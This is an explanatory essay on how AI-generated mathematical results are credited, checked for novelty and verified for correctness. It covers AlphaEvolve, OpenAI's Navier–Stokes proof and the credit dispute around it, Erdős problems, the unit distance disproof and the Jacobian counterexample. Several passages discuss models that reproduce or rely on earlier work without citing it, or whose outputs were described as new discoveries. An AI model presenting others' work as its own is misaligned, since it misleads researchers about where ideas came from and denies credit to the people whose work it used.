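5. The loop repeats, on the order of a million times. The database consists of separate "islands" of programs, and from time to time the system wipes the worse half of them and restarts them from the best programs on the others, so that the search does not get stuck on one idea.

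The search found a cap set of 512 points. People had chosen the problem, written the scoring rule and decided that the program should build the set greedily, one point at a time. The model and the selection procedure supplied the priority function, which nobody had written before. On a related problem, the human and machine contributions were harder to separate. The researchers read one of the winning programs, noticed a symmetry in it and restricted later searches to solutions with that symmetry. Those searches reached a better bound than the unaided search had.

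Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues presented in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), keeps the loop but lets the language models edit whole files of code, hundreds of lines long, rather than one short function. It also needs only thousands of samples, while FunSearch needed millions. Its best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers). The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using it twice reduces the 4×4 case to 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 and works for matrices of complex numbers.

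The model produced this method indirectly. The researchers gave AlphaEvolve a standard optimisation program that searches for multiplication methods numerically, and the system rewrote that program. The evaluator ran each version from many random starting points, rounded the numbers in the resulting methods to whole or half numbers, and checked whether each rounded method was exactly right. The researchers had also asked in the prompt for solutions close to whole numbers, which is a real hint but a general one that doesn't show how to get below 49.

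AlphaEvolve is well documented for several of the steps in the table. Novikov and colleagues credit two outside mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, with suggesting most of the other mathematical problems. They report that, across more than 50 of these problems, the system matched the best known result on about 75% and improved on it on about 20%. Anyone can check the 48-multiplication method by multiplying it out, without relying on Google's account of the search. Outsiders don't have the log of runs, so they cannot tell how much human adjustment came before the successful one.

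### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

This kind of search needs a score that ranks candidates. No such score exists for an unfinished long proof, so OpenAI took a different approach to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million to whoever settles whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The official problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show that flows stay smooth, and proving C or D would show that a flow can break down under a smooth external force.

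On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of how it reached the proof. On September 1, its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had resolved two Millennium Prize problems. They had also been training a new model since August 28, and its performance had jumped. They ran it on all the open Millennium problems and a few others, using groups of agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Different groups received different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem.

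The agents were also given easier problems, and one of these changed the course of the project. The Euler equations describe a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and showed that solutions of these equations can blow up even with no external force. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when one became available. They also used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance. It involved around 10,000 agents at once, and it finished on Saturday, September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to formalise the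 proof in Lean and verify it. (Whether the paper and the Lean files prove the same thing is a question about correctness, not provenance.)

According to OpenAI, people chose the problem, decided when to concentrate on it and controlled what the groups learned from one another. No step it describes involves a person supplying a mathematical idea. The follow-up prompts would show whether people contributed anything else, but OpenAI describes them without reproducing them.

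Much of the mathematics came from people outside the company. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Luis Martínez-Zoroa and his doctoral adviser Diego Córdoba. Most specialists were using computer simulations to look for a singularity, but these two built an infinite cascade of layers, each a well-behaved solution, that together produce one. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but their construction needed an external force that was not smooth. The remaining step was to make that force smooth, as the prize problem requires.

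Reports of the cost and the dates differ. OpenAI says it used about 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes and 300 billion for all the problems together. Quanta Magazine reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the cost at several million dollars. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million, so much of the gap between the two estimates disappears when both cover the same work. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* quotes Bubeck as saying that the proof took shape "over the weekend". According to OpenAI, the agents started on September 1 or early on September 2 and finished on the Saturday, but on either account the work began after the rumour.

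### The dispute over credit

The rumour concerned two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. They had been working together on blowup, using models from several companies, including OpenAI. By August 22 they had a proof, verified in Lean, of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth external force, but they had not solved Navier–Stokes. They announced the Euler proof late on September 7, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. According to Quanta Magazine, they had wanted more time for a readable write-up but hurried because OpenAI had heard about their work.

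Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and then used the same approach on the full problem. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that he also asked whether their private work in Codex had played a part. He said that Bubeck had pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because of Alpöge's employer and, when Buckmaster threatened to go public, had asked him why he would ruin his career. Buckmaster did not claim to know that OpenAI had used their data. According to eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026), he had said that morning that he was not accusing anyone, though he later publicly questioned OpenAI's statement that the new model's training began on August 28.

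OpenAI denies the central allegations. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that it offered to show them all its prompts. It acknowledges that the pair were first on the forced Euler problem and points out that its own Euler result is a different one, without a force. According to TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck says of the private calls that he got in touch to coordinate the two announcements and never tried to take away Alpöge's credit. He apologised for one remark. TNW could not verify either side's account.

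The two sides partly agree on the mathematics. Bubeck told reporters that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's, but that the Euler proof did not. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the approaches "appear to be different", which fits what Bubeck said about Euler better than what he said about Navier–Stokes. Similarity is weak evidence of copying here, because both teams could read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers, and versions C and D of the official problem already allow a smooth force.

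The question about training data is harder to settle. OpenAI says it accessed no specific user's data to solve the problem. It considers it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but says it can't rule it out. The dates allow for this, because the pair had their Euler proof at least six days before the date OpenAI gives for the start of the new model's training. Axios notes that OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' data by default and that people with personal accounts can opt out, so the answer depends partly on the pair's accounts and settings. An outside auditor would need the prompts to check whether OpenAI's staff passed on the pair's method, and the training records to check whether the model had learned from the pair's drafts.

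### What a rumour is worth

Even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, the rumour weakens the claim that the company made its discovery independently. News that someone has solved a problem is evidence that it can be solved, which makes an expensive attempt look much more worthwhile.

Suppose a laboratory thinks that a $5 million attempt has a 2% chance of success. It would expect to spend $250 million per solution and would probably use the money for something else. A credible rumour that others had just succeeded with similar tools might raise its estimate to 30%, lowering the expected cost to about $17 million. These numbers are invented, but Altman's explanation is consistent with a rumour having this kind of effect. He said that OpenAI had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and was curious whether its own could do it too. The rumour was wrong about Navier–Stokes,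 but it could still have raised OpenAI's estimate of its chances. OpenAI also cites its model's improvement as a reason for the attempt.

A rumour can include more than the fact that a solution exists. Someone who hears that the answer is "blowup" can stop trying to prove that flows stay smooth, which might save half the effort. Adding "with a smooth force, building on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa" would tell them far more, because few specialists were working in that direction. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI knew the direction. OpenAI describes only a rumour that two problems had been solved, and it says it gave all four versions to its agents, which would have been partly wasteful if it knew the answer.

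This matters for credit and for judging what the model could do unprompted, but not for whether the theorem was new, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had no proof of it either. OpenAI's agents found a proof after a rumour had helped persuade people to look for one. The case is therefore not good evidence that a system would have picked this problem, or that a company would have paid for the attempt, without that news.

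### One prompt to one agent

OpenAI makes a much stronger claim about its October release. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the company told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, no expert picked out promising attempts for those papers, and no staff member passed ideas between groups.

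The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results followed one fixed procedure and took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro on average. The exceptions include two of the more striking results, one on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and the other a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. A person edited the write-up of the zeta result to make it easier to read.

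A fixed procedure counts in OpenAI's favour because it leaves staff less room to tailor hints to each problem. But the model could have made twenty separate attempts at a problem, each from one prompt, and the successful attempt would still fit the description "one prompt". A single prompt can also be long and include a reading list or a suggested method. OpenAI also selected which results to publish, choosing only those it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times.

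Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that until people can use the model and replicate the results, they should "treat any claims about one-shotting problems with a single agent as unverified". That seems right even for results with a Lean proof. Lean can confirm the theorem, but not whether the model found the proof alone in three hours or with a mathematician's help over three weeks.

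Outsiders rerunning the model would need the original version, without access to the October manuscripts. If OpenAI releases a version that has since trained on them, success would show only that the model can repeat a known proof. Failure would not be conclusive either, because a model that solves a problem in 20% of its attempts will fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time.

### What mathematicians ask developers to disclose

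Mathematicians had asked for most of the missing records before October. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, by Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026), appeared in June with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. It asks that every paper include a section disclosing the tools and computing resources used. It also asks authors to search for the earlier work that made a result possible, since AI tools often fail to cite it, and to say when they cannot attribute an idea properly. The declaration says that only people should be authors and that they remain responsible for correctness. It asks collaborations with companies to meet at least the same standards, and criticises press releases and blog posts that announce results with too little information for scientific evaluation.

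OpenAI expressed respect for the signatories when it released its August results. Experts still accused the company of research misconduct over the release, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), the panel that OpenAI consulted before October, has nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Martin Hairer. Business Standard reports that OpenAI formed the group, but AGMAI says that OpenAI approached some of the members about an advisory board and that they instead set up an independent group, without pay. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that the members have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from confidentiality requirements.

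AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. Before making any recommendation, the group asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. The remaining requests cover how companies should publish their results if they continue such testing. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* lists several of these requests. The table compares them, along with two of the Leiden requests, with what OpenAI provided in October.

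| Request | What OpenAI provided in October |
|---|---|
| No advanced problems on inaccessible models (AGMAI) | Not met: the model is unreleased |
| Details of the model (AGMAI) | A general description, but no name |
| The prompts (AGMAI) | Withheld |
| Computing time (AGMAI) | Estimates and an average, but no figure for each problem |
| Formal proofs where possible (AGMAI) | Lean versions of many results, but not all |
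| Thorough credit to earlier work (Leiden) | A promise of better citations in future releases |
| Human responsibility for correctness (Leiden) | A promise to fix errors, with a warning that unformalised results may contain some |

OpenAI also published summaries of the model's reasoning for 10 of the 372 groups of results. These may help a specialist see where an idea came from, but a summary the company prepared afterwards is a poor substitute for the prompt and full output.

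Engadget reports that the advisory group "confirmed" the October results. This appears to be a mistake, because Mediafax reports the group's statement that its involvement does not validate the results, and International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed them.

The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, objected that OpenAI had consulted AGMAI and then ignored its main request. The Indian Express' *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'* reports that the association urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. The association's argument is mostly about who should do mathematics and for what purpose, and a reader can reject it and still want AGMAI's main request met. If mathematicians had access to the model, they could test the one-prompt claim. Otherwise, the next best evidence is the prompts and complete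 run logs, which OpenAI could publish without releasing the model.

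## Checking that the result is new

Checking whether a result is new requires a search for prior art, meaning earlier work, published or not, that already contains the result or its main idea. Prompts and run logs can show how a system reached the result, but not whether somebody else reached it first. Because no search can prove novelty, the person judging the claim also has to decide how strongly a search that finds nothing supports it.

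### How ten old solutions became ten discoveries

The October 2025 claim that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems began with a literature search. The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney told Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* that he had tried ChatGPT as a new way to check the literature on one problem, "and then it just told me there was a reference". He and Mark Sellke, who had recently gone on leave from a university post to work for OpenAI, then used it to find solutions to nine more. Their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists all ten as previously published solutions they had located.

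The mistake came from a change of wording. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke posted that the problems were "listed as open", which was true of Bloom's website. Weil's post, which he later deleted, called them "previously unsolved", which would mean that nobody had solved them anywhere. Some critics then wrongly gave the model too little credit. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own. By Sawhney's account, the model did give a reference, but people left it out when they described the result.

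An old solution to an Erdős problem is easy to miss, because Erdős scattered his problems across more than 1,500 papers and a later paper may solve one without mentioning him. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-generated proof of Problem 333 and said he believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely on its own. Within hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted that this was the second time he had made this mistake.

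### How to search for prior art

A careful search has five steps:

1. Write down each claim separately, including the final statement, the method and the intermediate results. An earlier paper may contain any of these without the others.
2. Search for each claim in several wordings and languages. Try older terminology, the vocabulary of neighbouring fields, and stronger theorems that would imply the claim. If a particular person posed the problem, read that person's later papers too, which would have turned up the 1977 solution. Language models are good at this kind of search, but they also invent references, so somebody has to open every paper they name.
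3. Ask specialists whether they have seen the idea before, as well as whether the argument is right. If the method comes from a different field than the problem, ask people from both.
4. Find out what the system itself could look up. This includes the live web, stored copies of it, files that users supplied and the training data.
5. Date everything. The important dates are the system's knowledge cutoff, its first complete answer and the earliest public version of anything similar, which may be a preprint that appeared years before the journal article.

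Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation, tracks 68 Erdős problems that were open when it compiled them in August 2026. Seventeen now have solutions, all dated after June 2026, the latest published training cutoff of any model it has evaluated. Those models therefore can't have learned these particular solutions in training. They could still have learned forgotten solutions from decades ago that nobody has connected with the problems.

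### The unit distance conjecture

The May 2026 disproof of the unit distance conjecture was checked much more carefully. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) reports that Lijie Chen ran OpenAI's model and that Sellke and Sawhney, the pair behind the October search, verified the proof. Nine outside mathematicians, including Bloom, then wrote a companion paper with a simplified proof, a survey of related literature and their own comments.

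The conjecture is about how fast the number of unit-distance pairs can grow as the number of points, *n*, increases. A row of evenly spaced points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. In 1946 Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that some more common distance becomes 1. On a grid with spacing 1, a point far from the edge has 4 neighbours at distance 1, 8 at distance √5 and 16 at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 therefore gives almost 8*n* unit pairs. Choosing the best distance for each *n* gives about

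*n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*)

pairs, where *c* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that this has to happen in any arrangement, and he eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof. The model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero.

The idea behind this comes from algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the whole numbers. The points of a grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Some primes split into two factors in this system, such as 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Choosing one factor from each prime gives a point on a circle, and different choices give different points on the same circle. Each new split prime therefore doubles the number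 of neighbours, from 8 at distance √5 to 16 at distance √65, since 65 = 5 × 13. But every new prime is larger than the last, so the circle and the grid both have to grow, which cancels most of the gain.

The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. A number field is the set of ordinary fractions enlarged with the roots of a polynomial, and its *degree* measures how far it has been enlarged (2 for the field that contains the Gaussian integers). In a field of high degree, a single small prime can split into many factors, so the number of choices grows exponentially with the degree without larger primes. But the integers of a high-degree field may be spread too thinly, and only some of the choices yield an actual number in the field. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich gives an infinite sequence of fields in which both problems stay limited. The construction treats the integers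 of such a field as points in a many-dimensional space, keeps those in a bounded region and projects them onto the plane.

Let *f* be half the degree, and let *A* and *B* be constants with *B* larger than *A*. The resulting set has at most *A*^*f* points and, ignoring a factor of two, at least *B*^*f* unit pairs. The number of pairs is then at least the number of points raised to the power log *B* / log *A*, which is greater than 1 and does not shrink as *f* grows. For example, if *A* were 100 and *B* were 110, the power would be about 1.02. In the simplified proof, the power exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is still enough to refute the conjecture. OpenAI (2026) credits Will Sawin of Princeton, one of the nine, with raising the excess to 0.014.

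### Which parts were new

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveys the literature, so readers can judge the result claim by claim.

| Claim or step | Earlier work |
|---|---|
| The conjecture is false | None found, and most experts believed the opposite |
| Number fields might give a counterexample | Not altogether new |
| A counting argument on prime factors yields many numbers of size 1 | Ellenberg and Venkatesh used a similar idea for another purpose |
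| Suitable fields of ever higher degree exist | Golod and Shafarevich; others had applied such fields to codes and sphere packing |
| Chosen primes can also split in these fields | Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had proved a stronger version |
| For this problem, let the degree grow | New |

The specialists' failed attempts are further evidence that nobody already had the result. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from fields of bounded degree. He had considered increasing the degree, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Sawin explains why the idea looked unpromising. The natural generalisation of Erdős's grid uses one fixed field, and every choice of field gives Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that a sequence of fields would do better. People who knew this much about the problem and the method would probably have recognised an earlier disproof.

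The table supports placing the result between combining and exploring in Boden's scheme, and Bloom calls it a natural but highly non-trivial generalisation of Erdős's construction. Arul Shankar gives the best argument that the model changed a rule: Erdős fixed the number field and varied the primes, whereas the model fixed the primes and varied the number field. But he adds that number theorists in some areas routinely make this switch. The model dropped a rule of one construction, which is a much smaller change than Kekulé made to chemistry.

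Timothy Gowers proposes roughly measuring the difficulty of such a step by the length of the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. He guesses that the list for this proof would be fairly short, starting with "look for a counterexample", and much shorter than the one for Guth and Katz's celebrated proof about distinct distances. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the right group of experts would have found the counterexample if someone had assembled them to look for one, but that nobody had a reason to. Both are assessing how novel the theorem is, and neither suggests that it was already known.

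Wood objects that the model's paper doesn't properly cite closely related work. Based on the model's recorded reasoning, Victor Wang thinks it probably used papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. A result can therefore be new to everyone and still lack credit to the people whose ideas it uses.

### How often earlier solutions turn up

Terence Tao started a public wiki that records AI contributions to Erdős problems and sorts them partly by what the literature already contained. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives counts for several of the wiki's categories. In about 25 cases, people played no significant part in the solution and someone later found comparable literature. In nearly 40 more, comparable literature was known beforehand. Another 80 or so are AI-assisted literature searches, and well over 100 are collaborations in which people contributed significantly. The counts can't be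 read as failure rates, because they depend on which problems people tried and chose to report, and "comparable" work need not contain the whole solution.

A Google DeepMind team ran a more systematic test in January 2026, using its Gemini model on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. The team classed 13 as addressed, five with seemingly new solutions and eight with solutions already in the literature. Quanta Magazine gives the split as four and nine, but on either count most of the solutions were already known. *From Solvers to Research* warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include both proofs and retrieved papers, and nobody had established that all 700 problems were open.

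Problem 728, which Barreto and his friend Liam Price solved with GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, was the first case where a determined search found no earlier solution. KoishiChan, a forum user who had often found earlier literature for supposed AI solutions, searched and found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports this and notes that an earlier solution might still exist.

### Whether closed training data make the question undecidable

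*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (Mossel, 2026) argues that outsiders cannot tell whether a model reasoned its way to a result or reproduced someone's work without credit. The answer depends on whether the training data contain a near-duplicate, and developers keep those data closed. Mossel concludes that claims about machine reasoning fail Karl Popper's requirement that scientific statements be open to refutation. He adds that a false claim of novelty can arise without anyone lying, when a model reports that it could not find the result by searching and the user then declares it new.

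Mossel asks developers to publish the training code, the training data in searchable form, the model itself and the full log of prompts and responses. He names IBM's Granite models as an exception because their developers already release the first three. Even this would not always show whether a result is new, because, as he points out, the data may contain the result in another language or formulation.

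His argument covers two claims that need separate answers. People can refute "Nobody had proved this before" without access to training data, and Barreto's claim about Problem 333 was refuted within hours. "The model worked this out for itself" is much harder to test from outside, and on this claim Mossel is largely right. The unit distance proof also shows that reasoning and plagiarism aren't the only two possibilities, since the model apparently relied on papers it failed to credit and still proved something that none of them contains.

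Experiments can give some evidence about the second claim. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked on the unit distance problem without internet access after OpenAI's announcement. After 15 rounds of exploration, it produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's solution. This suggests that a model can reach the idea without looking it up, provided that its training data ended before May 2026 and that the prompts gave no hint that the conjecture was false. The prompts matter a great deal because the people running the system already knew the answer.

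Whether a long search that finds nothing counts as evidence is a question of probability. Let *p* be the chance, before anyone searches, that an earlier solution exists, and let *d* be the chance that the search would find it if it did. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that an earlier solution exists is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

The table shows the calculation for two starting points. The 60% figure is close to the share of old solutions among DeepMind's 13, and suits an obscure problem. The 5% figure is a guess for a famous problem like the unit distance problem, where an earlier solution would have been big news.

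| Chance that the search finds an existing solution (*d*) | Obscure problem (*p* = 60%) | Famous problem (*p* = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 13% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 1.5% | 0.05% |

A search that finds no earlier solution is evidence that the result is new, and a thorough search can be strong evidence. But for an obscure problem, a quick search provides very little evidence, and any existing solution is probably also harder to find.

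The same calculation can include Mossel's worry. No outside search can find a document that exists only in a developer's private data, so *d* is zero for such documents. Suppose they account for 1 of the 60 percentage points. Even if the 99% search finds nothing, there is still about a 4% chance that someone had the result first, mostly because of the private documents. This is plausible, since the Navier–Stokes credit dispute is about unpublished drafts. It limits how certain a search can make us, but the search is still useful.

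### How well automated checks work

Researchers can estimate *d* by planting results whose source they already know and counting how many a search catches. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to test the automated novelty checks in systems that generate research ideas. They had a language model reword each of 95 published papers as a new-looking proposal at four levels of disguise, for a total of 380. The lightest disguise changed only the voice, while the heaviest started from a different theoretical viewpoint and replaced specific numbers with general statements. Each check compared a proposal with a pool of up to 20 papers that included the original. In a second run, they took the original out of the pool, so a correct check would let the proposal through.

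A check that rejects everything would catch every copy, so Liu and colleagues also needed ideas that should pass. They generated 3,000 proposals from 30 recent papers, identified those with a contribution that was absent from the earlier literature but appeared in later papers, and selected 400 of those. The table compares four existing checks with their own, ClaimNov.

| Check | Copies caught (of 380) | Rejected with the original removed (of 380) | Later-realised ideas rejected |
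|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' filter | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ARC (compares wording) | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

Two of these checks caught every copy, but they also rejected at least half of the ideas that other researchers went on to publish. At these rates, if a system produced 1,000 ideas and 100 were copies, AI Scientist v1 would reject all 100 copies and about 466 of the 900 original ideas. CoI-Agent and ClaimNov would each miss 3 copies, but CoI-Agent would reject about 34 originals and ClaimNov about 14. This difference is not statistically clear once the researchers allow for proposals that share a source.

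ClaimNov splits a proposal into a few claims, finds the most similar claims in the pool and rates how fully each one covers the new claim. A second model then gives a verdict based on all of this. When that model was given only the most similar abstracts, it rejected 11.8% of the ideas that were later realised, up from 1.5%. A stricter version, which failed a proposal if any central claim looked old, caught all 380 copies but rejected 56.8% of the later-realised ideas. The unit distance disproof might well fail this stricter test too, since several of its steps were already in the literature.

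The high catch rates mainly measure whether a check recognises a copy when it is given the original, which was always among 20 papers at most. Finding the right paper in the whole literature is harder. ClaimNov was also poor at naming sources for partly new work. The researchers took 100 ideas that were later realised and added to each one a contribution from an earlier paper. ClaimNov rightly passed 91 of the mixtures but ranked the earlier paper first for only 25, whereas a standard keyword search did so for 74. All the proposals were about AI research, and the model that wrote the disguises also judged them.

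Language models are worse at rating originality. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, compared research questions reconstructed from published papers with questions that models wrote after reading the same background literature. In 50 of these comparisons, two experts and two models judged which question was less obvious. The experts did not know which question a model had written.

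| Judge | Preferred the paper's question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 39 | 7 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 28 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 41 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 26 | 15 |

The experts said that many of GPT-5.5's questions imitated the form of a research gap but were narrow and stayed too close to the background papers. The study is small, and the two experts agreed in only 60% of cases. The published papers also came from the most cited tenth of their fields, so their questions were an unusually strong comparison. Even so, both models leaned the opposite way from both experts. Obviousness also differs from prior art, because a question can be obvious even if nobody has asked it. A language model is more useful for finding earlier papers that a specialist can read and compare with a claimed discovery than for scoring the discovery's novelty.

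## Checking that a mathematical result is correct

A false theorem will look new in any search for prior art, because nobody can have proved it before. Correctness needs separate checks, and it makes sense to begin with those that take the least work. Some results come with an object that anyone can test by calculation. A Lean proof takes a lot of work to write but little to run. Expert reading of a long proof usually takes the most work, and even a careful expert can miss an error.

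### A counterexample that anyone can check

The 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is the kind of result that takes the least work to check. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which move each point to a new one whose coordinates are polynomials in the old coordinates. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map sends different points close to it to different places, so it has an inverse there locally. According to the conjecture, a map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere also has an inverse everywhere, and that inverse is a polynomial map too. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* traces a version of the conjecture to Ludwig Kraus in 1884 and the current form to Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939.

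One map is enough to refute the conjecture, if its determinant is a nonzero constant and it sends two different points to the same place. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who was later involved in the Navier–Stokes credit dispute, posted such a map on July 20, 2026. According to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, he gave credit to Akhil Mathew for raising the question and to Anthropic's model Claude Fable for work that led to the map. It sends the point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with these coordinates:

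*f*₁ = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*f*₂ = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

*f*₃ = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0), because only the *z* in *f*₁ survives when *x* and *y* are zero. At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* equal −1/2, so

*f*₁ = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

*f*₂ = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

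*f*₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

Two different points therefore map to the same point, and *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) lists a third, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), that also maps there.

The determinant takes more work to check. It is calculated from a 3×3 table of the rates at which each new coordinate changes with *x*, *y* and *z*. Where *x* and *y* are both zero, the rows of this table are (0, 0, 1), (3*z*, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), so the determinant is −2. It is also −2 everywhere else. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes the full calculation as a tedious but simple calculus exercise, and computer algebra software can do it almost instantly. Ramos and colleagues also verified the counterexample in Isabelle, a proof assistant separate from Lean.

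Finding the map was much harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, Terence Tao points out that well over a thousand coefficients in the determinant have to cancel, which makes a brute-force search look hopeless. He then explains why they cancel. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, so it can be split into a linear and a quadratic part in three ways, and the multiplication map sends all three pairs to the same cubic. But if the linear and quadratic parts share no root, it stays clear which roots belong to which part when the cubic changes slightly, so the map has an inverse locally but not globally. The remaining step is to cut the space of pairs down to a three-dimensional one that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao finds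 a cut that works but has no fully satisfactory geometric reason for it.

Mathematicians could accept the result without this explanation or any record of how the map was found. Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, writes in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the example, apart from his use of AI. He accepted it anyway and set out to derive one by elementary means. How the map was found matters for judging what the AI system did, but the calculation is equally convincing whoever produced the map.

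The counterexample extends to every dimension above three, because a map can apply Alpöge's formulas to three coordinates and leave the others unchanged. The two-dimensional case is still open. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that computations have confirmed the conjecture in two dimensions for polynomials up to degree 100.

### When somebody has to read the proof

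Such a calculation cannot settle most theorems, because they cover infinitely many cases and rest on a long argument. The Jacobian conjecture also shows how easily mathematicians can miss errors in such arguments. According to Monash Lens, the well-known twentieth-century mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner were among those who claimed to have proved it, and others found subtle errors in every attempt.

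A later example is more worrying because an expert had checked the proof. In 2004 a mathematician who knew the history of failed proofs announced that Carolyn Dean had proved the two-dimensional case of the Jacobian conjecture. He had spent about a hundred hours going through every detail and declared the argument correct. It had a flaw, which Dean was still trying to repair some time later, according to a comment on Wikipedia's *Talk:Jacobian conjecture*. A discussion page is a weak source for the details, but the two-dimensional case is certainly still open.

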